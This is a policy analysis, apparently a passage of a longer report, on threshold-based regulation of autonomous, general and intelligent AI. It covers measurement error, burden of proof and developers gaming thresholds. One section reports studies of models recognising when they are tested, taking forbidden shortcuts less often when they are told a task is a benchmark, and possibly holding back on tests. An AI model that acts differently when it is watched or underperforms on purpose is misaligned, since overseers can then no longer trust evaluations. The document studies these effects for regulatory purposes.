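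The software table sets the minimum work that engineers must do before they can assess the risk. It looks like a risk matrix, but the department stresses that it is not an assessment of risk. If engineers leave the required work unfinished, the programme's manager must record a high risk for an index of 1 or a serious risk for an index of 2, then either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. Missing evidence therefore counts against the software, much as Aguirre's safe harbours put the burden of proof on the developer.

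The military standard, MIL-STD-882E, permits approved changes to its tables. An Air Force supplement for a test complex, for example, treats serious software risks as high. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, a 2025 paper, notes that the military standard gives little detail on which safeguards suit each level of risk, and proposes borrowing them from ISO 26262, the car standard.

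### Classes without a record of failures

Aguirre argues that weakness in any of the three AI properties helps people keep control. The properties therefore resemble the car standard's controllability or the military standard's control category, rather than likelihood or severity. None of them measures how bad an accident would be, so an agent that books restaurants and an agent that runs a power grid could have identical scores. All three engineering schemes rate severity separately, as do Toh and Jain with their axis for the consequences of failure.

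Severity is harder to rate for a general AI system than for ordinary software. Ordinary software can do only as much damage as the equipment it controls allows, so engineers who analyse a braking system know they are looking for crashes. A general agent has no fixed equipment, so the worst outcome depends on what its users connect it to and what it reaches by itself.

The engineering scales also stop too low. In the military standard, an accident that kills one person or costs at least $10 million can fall in the top category, "catastrophic". The catastrophes that the ARCH Act covers would fall in the same category, and so would the end of civilisation. A scale for AI would need several more categories at the top.

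The greatest difference with AI is the lack of data on failures. Car engineers can observe how often people drive in heavy rain, and blood services can count infections among donors. If they put a hazard in the wrong class, accidents will eventually expose the mistake. The Department of Defense requires managers to have a risk accepted again when accident reports or user feedback show that they misjudged its level. Regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes caused by systems in the triple intersection, and they could not responsibly wait to collect one.

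AI regulators lack the data needed for Wall's alternative, a full quantitative model, which strengthens the case for simple ratings. But without that data, they also can't check the ratings. The sum in ISO 26262 works only if a step on each scale changes the risk by a similar factor, and nobody yet knows whether one step in autonomy changes the risk as much as one step in generality or as much as five. Cox noted that even for ordinary hazards, little research had tested whether risk matrices improve decisions.

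The military approach to software does not need a failure rate, so it is the easiest of these schemes to adapt. Its weak point is that it relies on engineers reading a program's code and tracing how it will respond to a fault. A language model's code is fairly short, and the model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers set during training, which no one can read in the same way. According to a presentation published by NDIA, the US defence industry's association, the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. A regulator could copy the table's rows and columns today, but would have to find other evidence to require at the highest level.

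## What measurement error does to each design

Inspectors have to judge a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence from test results, and some of those results will be wrong. The six example systems have had exact scores so far. When scores contain errors, a ban, a set of tiers and a graded score fail in different ways, even if all three rely on the same tests.

### Three yes-or-no tests

In the simplest case, a regulator has one test each for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the only possible results are "strong" and "not strong". Each test gives a "strong" result for 90% of systems that are strong in that property and 10% of those that are weak in it, and the tests err independently. A ban on systems that are strong in all three properties requires three "strong" results. Such a system has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, chance of getting all three, so the ban misses more than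 a quarter of the systems it targets.

The table gives the chance that a rule applies to a system, depending on how many properties are truly strong.

| Truly strong properties | Rule needs all three positive | Rule needs at least two | Rule needs at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 82.8% | 99.1% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 17.2% | 91.9% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% |

If the law is meant to reach only systems that are strong in all three properties, every system caught below the top row is a false alarm. The ban produces few false alarms. A two-of-three rule catches nearly every real target but also five in six of the systems that are strong in only two properties, and a disjunctive cutoff catches almost every system that is strong in at least one. A legislature that also wants to regulate those systems would not count them as errors.

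The ban needs very accurate tests because missing one strong property exempts a system from every duty. To catch 90% of its targets, it would need each test to recognise a strong property 96.5% of the time, and to catch 99%, it would need 99.7%. The same errors matter less under Aguirre's tiers. A system in the triple intersection is placed in RT-3 73% of the time and in RT-2 another 24%, and RT-2 still requires an approved safety case.

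Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these failures. If 1,000 systems were spread evenly through the cube, eight would be in the triple intersection. The ban would catch about six of them and wrongly prohibit about 12 others, which is two-thirds of all the systems it banned. It would still classify 98.6% of the 1,000 systems correctly, because most of them are far from the corner.

### Scores with a margin of error

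Real tests usually give a score. If each measured score varies around the true one with a standard deviation of 0.1, about two-thirds of measurements fall within 0.1 of the truth. A system with a true score of 0.85 on every property then has a 69% chance of measuring at least 0.8 on any one of them. Its chance of doing so on all three is 0.69³, or 33%, so the ban would miss this system about two times in three.

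Averaging the three measured scores before applying the cutoff of 0.8 typically reduces the error in the result, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The standard deviation of the mean is 0.1/√3, or 0.058, and the system passes the cutoff with a probability of 81%.

Applied to the six example systems, the two rules give these results.

| System | Chance that all three scores reach 0.8 | Chance that the mean reaches 0.8 |
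|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Driverless car | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Passive expert adviser | below 0.1% | 7% |
| Near-miss agent | 7% | 36% |
| Just-over agent | 16% | 57% |
| Held-back agent | 44% | 99% |

The just-over agent is the only one the ban should catch, but the ban catches it one time in six. It catches the legal held-back agent almost three times as often. Measurement error has to lift only one of the held-back agent's scores over the cutoff for it to be caught, while the just-over agent is caught only if error pushes none of its three scores below.

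The ban depends on the lowest of three noisy scores, which tends to be too low because its error is usually negative. For the agent just over the cutoff, whose true scores are all 0.81, the lowest measured score averages about 0.73. A disjunctive cutoff has the opposite bias because it depends on the highest score, which tends to be too high.

A regulator can correct for this without giving up the ban. Lowering the cutoff on measured scores from 0.80 to 0.70 would raise the chance of catching the system at 0.85 from 33% to 81%, the same as under the mean. The ban would then also catch the near-miss agent about half the time, but still not the passive expert adviser. Repeating each test nine times and averaging the results would also give an 81% chance with the cutoff left at 0.80, if the errors were independent across repetitions.

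Using the mean has a drawback that better measurement can't reduce. An adviser with perfect generality and intelligence but an autonomy of 0.40 has a mean of exactly 0.80, so the averaging rule applies to it half the time, while the ban almost never does. If low autonomy keeps such a system under control, the averaging rule restricts it unnecessarily.

Measurement errors do less harm when duties rise smoothly with a score. Under the earlier rule of 1,000 testing hours times the product of the three scores, the agent just over the cutoff must undergo 531 hours of testing, and independent errors in the scores typically change that by about 115 hours in either direction. The errors cancel on average, so the developer is as likely to do somewhat too much testing as too little.

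### When the tests share an error

All these figures are based on the optimistic assumption that errors are independent. One laboratory may test all three properties with the same software, and if that software connects the model to its tools badly, every score will be too low.

In the extreme case where the three errors are identical, the system at 0.85 passes either all three cutoffs or none, and it passes them exactly when its mean does. Its probability of passing is then 69% under both rules, so the gap between them disappears.

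| Correlation between errors | Chance that all three scores reach 0.8 | Chance that the mean reaches 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 73% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% |

Shared errors thus help the ban and hurt the mean, which relies on errors cancelling. Neither rule corrects for a method that is always wrong in the same direction. If the faulty software lowers every score by 0.1, the system measures 0.75 on each property and escapes both rules, however often the laboratory repeats the tests. A smooth duty would weaken but still apply. The just-over agent's three scores would drop to 0.71, and its required testing would fall by a third, to 358 hours.

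### What universities found about pass rules

Universities have long faced the same choice between requiring students to pass every course and letting a high grade in one make up for a low grade in another. A competent student who fails is like a dangerous system that the law misses, and an undeserving student who passes is like a false alarm.

Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, used simulations based on the grades of first-year psychology students in Rotterdam to compare such rules. Simulation was necessary because nobody can observe a student's true ability. The simulated students took 8 or 12 tests, marked from 1 to 10, under 144 combinations of conditions that varied the tests' reliability, the correlations between them and the number of resits allowed. For each rule, Yocarini compared the decision based on noisy grades with the decision the same rule would have reached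 using true grades. The results are averages over all the conditions.

| Rule | Deserving students who failed | Undeserving students who passed | All students misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5.5 in every course | 31% | 21% | 24% |
| Average of at least 5.5 | 2% | 62% | 6% |
| At least 6.5 in every course | 42% | 7% | 10% |
| Average of at least 6.5 | 5% | 44% | 23% |

Requiring a pass in every course fails many more deserving students, as the arithmetic above predicts. The 62% applies to a small group, because few students had a true average below 5.5. At the stricter standard of 6.5, the conjunctive rule misjudges fewer students overall but fails over two-fifths of those who deserve to pass. The overall error is low because hardly any students truly reach 6.5 in every course, so failing nearly everyone is mostly correct. A ban on a rare kind of AI system would look accurate for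 the same reason.

Resits explain part of the false passes, since each new attempt gives a weak student another chance of a lucky grade. Retesting AI systems would instead produce more false fails, because a developer wants its system to fail the tests and so escape the ban. If the law let developers repeat all three yes-or-no tests and rely on the outcome that favored them, the ban's catch rate would drop from 73% to 53%.

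Yocarini found that the choice of rule matters less when the tests are highly correlated, and recommends letting high scores offset low ones mainly within groups of related courses. An earlier simulation study, *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions* (Douglas, 2007), found that adding scores worked consistently well across almost all conditions. Both results concern classification errors, so a legislature can't use them to decide whether generality is a fair substitute for autonomy.

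Measurement error gives even a legislature that rejects all compensation in principle a reason to allow some in practice. Yocarini cites a 1962 proof by the test theorist Frederic Lord that separate cutoffs are not the best rule for noisy scores, even when the true standard is to pass every test. For example, one AI system might measure 0.79, 1.00 and 1.00 on the three properties, while another measures 0.81 on all three. If every true score from 0 to 1 was equally likely before measurement, the chance that a system's true scores meet all three cutoffs is 41% for the uneven system and 15% for the balanced one. Yet a ban that applies the cutoffs directly to measured scores prohibits the balanced system and permits the uneven one.

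### How far AI evaluations can be trusted

The standard deviation of 0.1 was an assumption, and it may be too low for the strongest models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces one of the most closely watched measurements, the "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time, so it measures a mixture of autonomy and intelligence. In a review of its own method, METR (2026) reported that the uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction, mainly because the result depends on which of some 230 tasks are in the test.

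METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a time horizon of almost 12 hours. The estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out publicly available tasks. A law with a ten-hour threshold would have covered the model if those tasks were included and exempted it if they weren't, and METR considers both choices reasonable. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

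METR also found that better performance can lower the score. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which lengthened the estimated time horizon. A law that tied a developer's duties directly to this number would have eased them when the model became more reliable.

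Errors of this kind grow as models approach the limit of the tests, whereas Yocarini's simulations assumed less error for stronger students because they guess less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in mid-2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A ban on the triple intersection therefore has to rely on AI tests in the range where they are least reliable.

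METR's measurements also illustrate an error shared across models, because they all depend on estimates of how long people need for each task. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in those estimates, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The estimated pace of progress hardly changed in any version of the analysis. Comparisons between models can thus be fairly sound even when a fixed legal threshold is badly misplaced.

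Other evaluations have more basic faults. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes how errors build up when one program writes the tasks, another plays the user and a third marks the answers. In a rough model with illustrative numbers, those stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid information, leaving 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban also collects concrete failures. In one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%. Of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 gave no measure of whether markers agreed more often than they would by chance. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that a regulator who relies on benchmark scores inherits their faults.

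A newer difficulty is that models often recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure doesn't show whether this suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

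Evidence on that effect is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which stated awareness of a test had little influence on the behaviour of openly available models. It also describes earlier tests in which reasoning about being evaluated made a model less likely to act covertly. In a small experiment by peralice (2026), reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, and in 7% after the experimenter added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark. The same line made almost no difference for the preceding model (57% and 53%).

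Anthropic also examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 for signs that it knew it was being tested. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company judged that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. It published little about how large the changes were, or whether they made the model look safer or less safe.

These findings matter more for safety cases than for measuring the three properties. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a benchmark on which models were more sensitive to tests of safety than to tests of ability, so scores for generality and intelligence may be less affected. Autonomy scores are more likely to be affected, since a model that asks permission more often when a task looks like a test will appear less independent than it is. If a model held back on tests in general, all its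 scores would fall together, and neither averaging the scores nor repeating the tests would remove the error.

### Who should bear the doubt

Some systems will always fall within the margin of error, so a law has to specify how to treat them. It could require the regulator to prove that a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, or it could require the developer to prove that the system is weak in at least one of them, as Aguirre's safe harbours do.

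The difference is large. If "prove" means 95% confidence, someone testing a property whose true score is exactly 0.8 would wrongly succeed one time in 20. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the regulator needs a measured score above 0.96 on all three properties, while the developer needs a score below 0.64 on any one of them. The table shows how often each system would be banned.

| System | Regulator must prove strength | Developer must prove weakness |
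|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Driverless car | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Passive expert adviser | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Near-miss agent | below 0.1% | 79% |
| Just-over agent | below 0.1% | 88% |
| Held-back agent | 2% | 94% |

If the regulator bears the burden of proof, even a system with perfect scores on all three properties would escape the ban about three times in four. Shifting the burden to the developer means the ban catches all three agents most of the time and still permits systems with a plain weakness. This disadvantages developers of systems like the near-miss agent, which is legal but hard to prove legal.

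This arrangement favors developers, because they need a lucky result on only one of the three properties. A system at exactly 0.8 on every property would have a 14% chance of getting at least one. If the law made the developer name the supposedly weak property before testing began, the chance would fall to 5%.

How much doubt is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who considers a missed system as bad as a wrongly banned one should ban only when the chance of the triple intersection exceeds 50%. If a missed system is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. The system that measured 0.79, 1.00 and 1.00 had a 41% chance, and the one that measured 0.81 on all three had a 15% chance, so both would be legal under the 50% standard and illegal under the 10% one. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) takes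 a similar view of evidence in general, rejecting any universal threshold for accuracy and making the proof required depend on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what alternatives exist. A demanding standard would be justified for a developer whose release can't be undone, but not for one who can withdraw the product next week.

Developers are also better placed to resolve the doubt, since they have the model and can run more tests. But they should not choose the tests, because a company asked to prove that its model is weak would prefer the ones that give a lower result. METR's two figures for Opus 4.6 show how much the choice of tasks can change a result, even when no one cheats.

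Shifting the burden of proof to the developer does not solve the problem of shared errors either. If a faulty method lowers every score by 0.1, the developer of the agent just over the cutoff can wrongly show that it falls below the cutoff 54% of the time, up from 12%. A regulator would need separate evidence that the tests draw out what a system can do, such as results from a second laboratory using different software.

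A graded score allows a softer version of the same burden, with duties based on the highest score that is plausible given the evidence. The just-over agent's mean is 0.81, but after one round of testing the upper limit of a 95% estimate is about 0.91, so its duties would initially be based on that higher score. Nine independent rounds would lower the limit to 0.84.

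## Building just under the thresholds

A developer can change an AI agent to keep it under a threshold. If heavy duties start at a score of 0.80, developers have a reason to design agents that score 0.79.

Economists know this behaviour mainly from taxes. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes notches, where a small change in what someone does causes a jump in their total tax bill, from kinks, where only the tax rate on each extra dollar rises. Bunching is the clustering of people, firms or products on the favourable side of a threshold.

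Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, gives the example of a US tax credit for retirement savings. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim back 50% of up to $2,000 in savings, but with $30,001 they could claim only 20%. One extra dollar of income could cost them $600. A couple who understood the rule would not choose an income of $30,300, so one would expect incomes to cluster at $30,000, with a gap just above it.

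The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose a developer earns 100 for each unit of autonomy, and duties costing 10 begin at a score of 0.80. A system scoring 0.79 earns 79, while one scoring 0.85 earns 85 minus 10, or 75. The developer gains from crossing the threshold only if the system scores above 0.89, so almost no systems should score between 0.80 and 0.89. A ban would extend this gap to the top of the scale, because a prohibited system earns nothing.

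In practice, the range just above a threshold is seldom empty. Slemrod describes a study of Pakistan's income tax in which many wage earners stayed in that range even though a lower income would have left them better off. Self-employed people, who have more control over the income they report, responded more. The amount of bunching under an AI law would likewise depend on how easily and precisely developers can adjust a system.

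### Fuel economy and French payrolls

Carmakers can adjust their products quite precisely. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) studied the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls. The tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4. From 1991, every step fell between ratings ending in .4 and .5. Without the tax, about as many models should have ratings ending in .4 as in .5. Between 1991 and 2009, 99 taxed models had ratings ending in .4 and 150 had ratings ending in .5, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

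The pattern did not appear among cars efficient enough to escape the tax, or among light trucks, which are exempt. It was stronger for models that sold well, as expected if each adjustment has a fixed cost.

Most of the available adjustments are small, and carmakers can make them late. An engine or a body shape takes years to design, but if a preliminary test puts a car just below a step, its maker can switch to low-friction lubricants, add a spoiler or reprogram the gearbox. Repeating the test until it gives a lucky result does not help much, because US rules require carmakers to report and average every valid test.

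Some thresholds depend on a product's category, and manufacturers can respond by designing new kinds of product. Slemrod reports that when Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, manufacturers began to sell a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats soon went on sale.

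The best-known study of firms at a threshold comes from France, where many labour laws apply only to companies with 50 or more employees. These companies must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other things. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012) found a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same headcount two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. They estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour and reduced French output by 3.4%, mainly because wages in France do not fall easily.

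Much of that spike may be due to under-reporting. It appears in the employee numbers that firms declare on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted employees from payroll records instead and found no spike. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce jumped from about 50% to 70% once their true size reached 50. Misreporting carried little risk, because the legally relevant headcount was hard to calculate and nobody published it. The declared figure was usually the only one that unions and employees could see. The share of firms that had a works council or were trying to elect one rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared size passed 49.

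Misreporting of firm size weakens the estimate of the cost, since firms that ignore a rule do not bear its burden. In a longer paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu also compared firms on either side of the threshold and suggest that it may have had only limited effects on their growth. Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data. They found a weaker break at 50 but similar costs, because their estimate depends mostly on how few firms there are at all sizes above the threshold. The cost is still disputed, but there is strong evidence that firms misreport their size.

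An AI developer could get under a threshold by making the system less autonomous, general or intelligent, or by lowering only its reported score. The second is easier if the law relies on the developer's own figures.

### The price of escaping a ban

Suppose a developer earns 100 for each unit of each of the three properties. A system that scores 0.95 for autonomy, generality and intelligence earns 285, and a ban with thresholds of 0.8 prohibits it. If the developer cuts one property to 0.79, the system becomes legal and earns 269, just under 6% less. The product of the three scores, a rough measure of risk, falls only from 0.86 to 0.71.

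Any system could be moved out of the prohibited corner with a small reduction in its scores. Even one with perfect scores would lose only 21 of its 300 points, or 7%. If the developer cut its autonomy, the result would be the held-back agent.

Developers would cut whichever property they lose least by cutting. For a system that scores 0.82 for intelligence and 0.95 for both autonomy and generality, that would be intelligence, with a loss of 3. When the scores are similar, they would probably cut autonomy, because they can lower it with software added after training.

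The 6% loss assumes that income rises with the sum of the three scores. If customers pay mainly for a system that can do a whole job unattended, income may rise in proportion to the product of the scores instead. The same cut would then reduce income by 17%, because the product falls by 17%.

Measurement error also makes avoiding a ban more expensive. If each measured score has a standard deviation of 0.1, a system with true scores of 0.79, 0.95 and 0.95 would still measure at least 0.8 on all three properties 40% of the time. A developer willing to accept only a 5% chance of a ban would have to lower autonomy to about 0.64. Income would fall by 11% to 254, and the product of the three scores would fall to 0.58. A noisy test can therefore keep developers further from the threshold than an exact one, but only if they cannot run the official test privately and adjust the system until it passes.

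Aguirre's count-based tiers create three notches, while the ban creates one. The table shows the options for the developer of the system that scores 0.95 on everything, excluding the cost of any duties.

| Properties cut to 0.79 | Income | Product of the scores | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 285 | 0.86 | RT-3 |
| One | 269 | 0.71 | RT-2 |
| Two | 253 | 0.59 | RT-1 |
| All three | 237 | 0.49 | RT-0 |

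Under the ban, the developer has no reason to go beyond the first cut. Under the tiers, each further cut costs 16 and is worth making if it saves more than 16 in duties. If every step down saves that much, the developer ends up just under all three thresholds and has no duties.

For this developer the tiers work better than the ban, since the product of the three scores is 0.49 instead of 0.71. They work worse for the maker of the passive expert adviser, because they would reward the maker for turning it into an agent. The adviser scores 0.30 for autonomy, 0.90 for generality and 0.95 for intelligence. It earns 215 and has the duties of RT-2. If its maker could give up some breadth and expertise and make it far more autonomous, with 0.79 on each property, it would earn 237 and owe no duties, even though the product would almost double, from 0.26 to 0.49.

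### The chip that missed one threshold

Nvidia has already avoided US export controls on AI chips by selling a chip that fell below one of their thresholds. The rule of October 2022 restricted sales to China of chips that combined high processing performance with an interconnect of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The interconnect carries data between chips, and developers need it to train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but an interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second, so it was legal to export.

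In *DeepSeek*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Gregory Allen (2025) explains why the response surprised officials. Allen, who studies AI policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, drew on government sources. Officials knew that the rule would block the A100 and the forthcoming H100, and they expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017. They assumed that Nvidia would need several years, as is usual for a new AI chip, to design one that stayed under one threshold.

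Nvidia did not need a new design, because it can modify its chips after manufacture. This ability, along with the redundancy built into the chips, limits the damage from defects. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow the interconnect, leaving the processors unchanged. The H800 was a similarly reduced version of the H100.

According to Allen's sources, officials realised by December 2022 that the rule would not work as intended. They did not change it until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion from the end of October 2022 to the end of October 2023. That figure includes products other than the A800 and H800. The precise sales of those two chips are unknown, but Allen describes the number sold as enormous.

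In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, replaced the old test with one that had no interconnect condition, so manufacturers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the interconnect. The new test also measured performance density, or processing performance relative to the chip's area. Otherwise, a manufacturer could have sold smaller chips, each below the processing limit, for customers to combine. The rule also created a second band of controls below the first, so a chip that just missed the top band could still be controlled.

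Nvidia responded with another chip, the H20. According to *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* in Tom's Hardware, the H100 can be 3.3 to 6.69 times as fast as the H20 on AI data formats. Nvidia had to give up far more performance than in 2022, when it slowed one part of the A100 by a third. The H20 still sold very well in China. It outperformed most of the AI processors that China could mass-produce, and Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's software.

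In January 2026 the government relaxed its policy, but with conditions that make a small redesign less useful. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), an application to export a chip to China gets individual review only if the chip's processing performance is below 21,000 on the government's scale and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The government presumes that it will refuse any other application. This is a disjunctive cutoff, because reaching either limit is enough to put a chip on the strict side. A manufacturer could avoid the 2022 restrictions by lowering one specification, but a chip that exceeds both of the 2026 limits has to be brought below both to qualify.

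Other conditions address redesign more directly. An independent US laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications, using samples it chooses. The exporter must explain any change in those specifications since the chip's launch. Exports of a product to China cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped of the same product to US customers, measured by total processing performance. A version made only for China would have no US sales, so its allowance would be zero.

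Dates can act as notches too. Slemrod notes that when the top US tax rate on capital gains rose from 20% in 1986 to 28% in 1987, investors sold an extraordinary amount at the end of 1986. Chip buyers behave similarly. In comments reported in Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025), Allen said that the government signalled its limits on high-bandwidth memory in July 2024 and imposed them that December. Huawei used the time to build a stockpile that would last for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it did not delay its 2022 rule by six months because buyers could have used the delay to stockpile. A ban on the triple intersection would also encourage developers to release systems before it took effect, especially if it exempted those already on the market.

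### Splitting a system between companies

Companies can also avoid a threshold by dividing a product. The annual property tax in one zone of Jerusalem in 2010 was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones. Slemrod repeats a story that some people bought two adjacent flats below the limit and knocked down the wall between them.

In the AI version, one company sells a general expert model that only answers questions. It scores 0.30 for autonomy and 0.95 for both generality and intelligence. Another company sells a program that gives any model goals, tools and a memory. The program has no expertise, so it is not strong in generality or intelligence. Neither product is in the triple intersection, but a customer who installs both has a system that scores 0.95 on all three properties. If the ban applies to each product as sold, neither company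 has broken it, but the customer may have, and there could be thousands of such customers.

Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy deals with the simplest cases, because it includes autonomy that somebody can easily add. But if a modest program can turn almost any general expert model into an agent, the passive expert adviser also counts as strongly autonomous, and the ban covers it. The autonomy condition then excludes almost nothing, so in practice the rule requires only generality and intelligence. It covers 4% of the cube, five times as much as before, and prohibits the kind of tool that Aguirre wants developers to build instead.

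A narrower reading of "easily" would protect such tools but leave room for companies to divide a system between them. If the second company spends months training the model to act by itself, the first can reasonably say that this was not easy, and the law can treat the second as the builder of a new system. Responsibility is less clear if the first company trains its model to work smoothly with other people's agent programs but sells none itself, or if volunteers write the program and give it away.

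Developers can divide generality as well. A company could sell ten autonomous expert agents, each limited to one field such as tax or chemistry, with a simple dispatcher that sends each task to the right one. Each agent is narrow, like a driverless car, but the suite is fairly general, so its legality depends on whether the regulator counts the agents and dispatcher as one system or as eleven separate ones.

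A graded score has the same weakness as a sharp cutoff if the regulator scores the parts separately. The passive model's product is 0.27, while the combined system's is 0.86. Aguirre's proposal for joint liability handles split systems better than a cutoff or a graded score, because the companies share responsibility for the combined system.

### Signs of avoidance at compute thresholds

Some legal duties already depend on how much computation is used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the withdrawn US executive order of 2023 required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. If developers trimmed their training runs to avoid such duties, models should cluster just below each threshold, with a gap just above it.

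The largest developers have not stayed below the European threshold. Grok 4's training run, for example, used about fifty times as much computation. This is only weak evidence about how developers respond in general, because a company at the frontier would have to give up most of its computation to get below the threshold, and the duties it would avoid are much lighter than a ban. Avoidance is more likely among companies that would otherwise be slightly above the threshold.

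Bunching just below a compute threshold would be hard to detect. Sallee and Slemrod had more than a thousand ratings of taxed cars, each accurate to a tenth of a mile per gallon. Far fewer AI models come close to a compute threshold, and outsiders often have to estimate how much computation a developer used. Garicano and colleagues' model of French firms shows how quickly errors in the data can hide bunching. They estimated a measurement error of about 12%. If it were about 50%, the break in the numbers would be almost impossible to see. Estimates of training computation can easily be that uncertain.

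A training run just under a threshold would not prove that the developer was trying to avoid regulation. Developers can also improve a model by using more computation when it runs, which may be better value than more training. A developer that shifts its spending for this reason will report less training computation with or without a threshold. Internal planning documents would be better evidence of avoidance, as would a sudden change in the size of training runs after a law passes. Sallee and Slemrod looked for a similar change in Canada, where the government introduced fuel economy rebates and taxes with little warning in 2007, and found that carmakers modified vehicles close to the new thresholds.

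### When steering developers is the point

A defender of the ban can reply that this avoidance is a success, because developers who weaken one of the three properties have done what the law requires. On this view, it is good that compliance sacrifices so little, since society avoids the dangerous combination and loses only 6% of the system's value.

Small drones suggest that a threshold can reduce harm even when manufacturers bunch just below it. In the United States, hobbyists do not have to register a drone that weighs less than 250 grams, and the Chinese manufacturer DJI designed its Mavic Mini to weigh 249. In Japan, where the limit was then 200 grams, DJI sold a version with a lighter battery that weighed 199. A 249-gram drone does less damage than a 400-gram one when it falls on someone, so if DJI would otherwise have built the heavier drone, the threshold made people safer.

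The fuel economy tax achieved less at its thresholds. Moving a car from 14.4 to 14.5 miles per gallon saves little fuel, and Sallee and Slemrod calculate that such small adjustments did more harm than good. The drone threshold can lead to substantial product changes, but carmakers often made only slight ones. Lowering an AI system's autonomy from 0.95 to 0.79 is somewhere between the two, and lowering it from 0.81 to 0.79 is closer to what the carmakers did.

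The benefit also depends on how steeply risk rises near the threshold. In the logistic formula, a larger k means a steeper rise, and the calculated benefit when the developer cuts one property from 0.95 to 0.79 varies greatly with k.

| Measure of risk | Fall in risk from the cut |
|---|---|
| Plain product of the scores | 17% |
| Logistic formula, k = 10 | 42% |
| Logistic formula, k = 100 | 73% |
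| Logistic formula, k = 1,000 | over 99% |

If risk jumps at 0.8, the reply is correct, and the ban greatly reduces risk while requiring developers to give up little. If risk rises gradually, a system just under 0.8 keeps most of the danger, but the law no longer applies to it. Nobody has measured how steeply risk rises, so a defender of the ban cannot assume the reductions are large.

A reduction made to keep a system under a threshold also has to be hard for customers to undo. Nvidia limited the A800's interconnect by blowing fuses, and customers could not easily restore it. Some cars with manual gearboxes force the driver to shift from first gear to fourth at certain speeds, supposedly to reduce the Gas Guzzler Tax, but drivers can buy kits that claim to disable the feature. An agent that stops to ask for approval is more like the car, since a customer can write a short program that approves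 every request.

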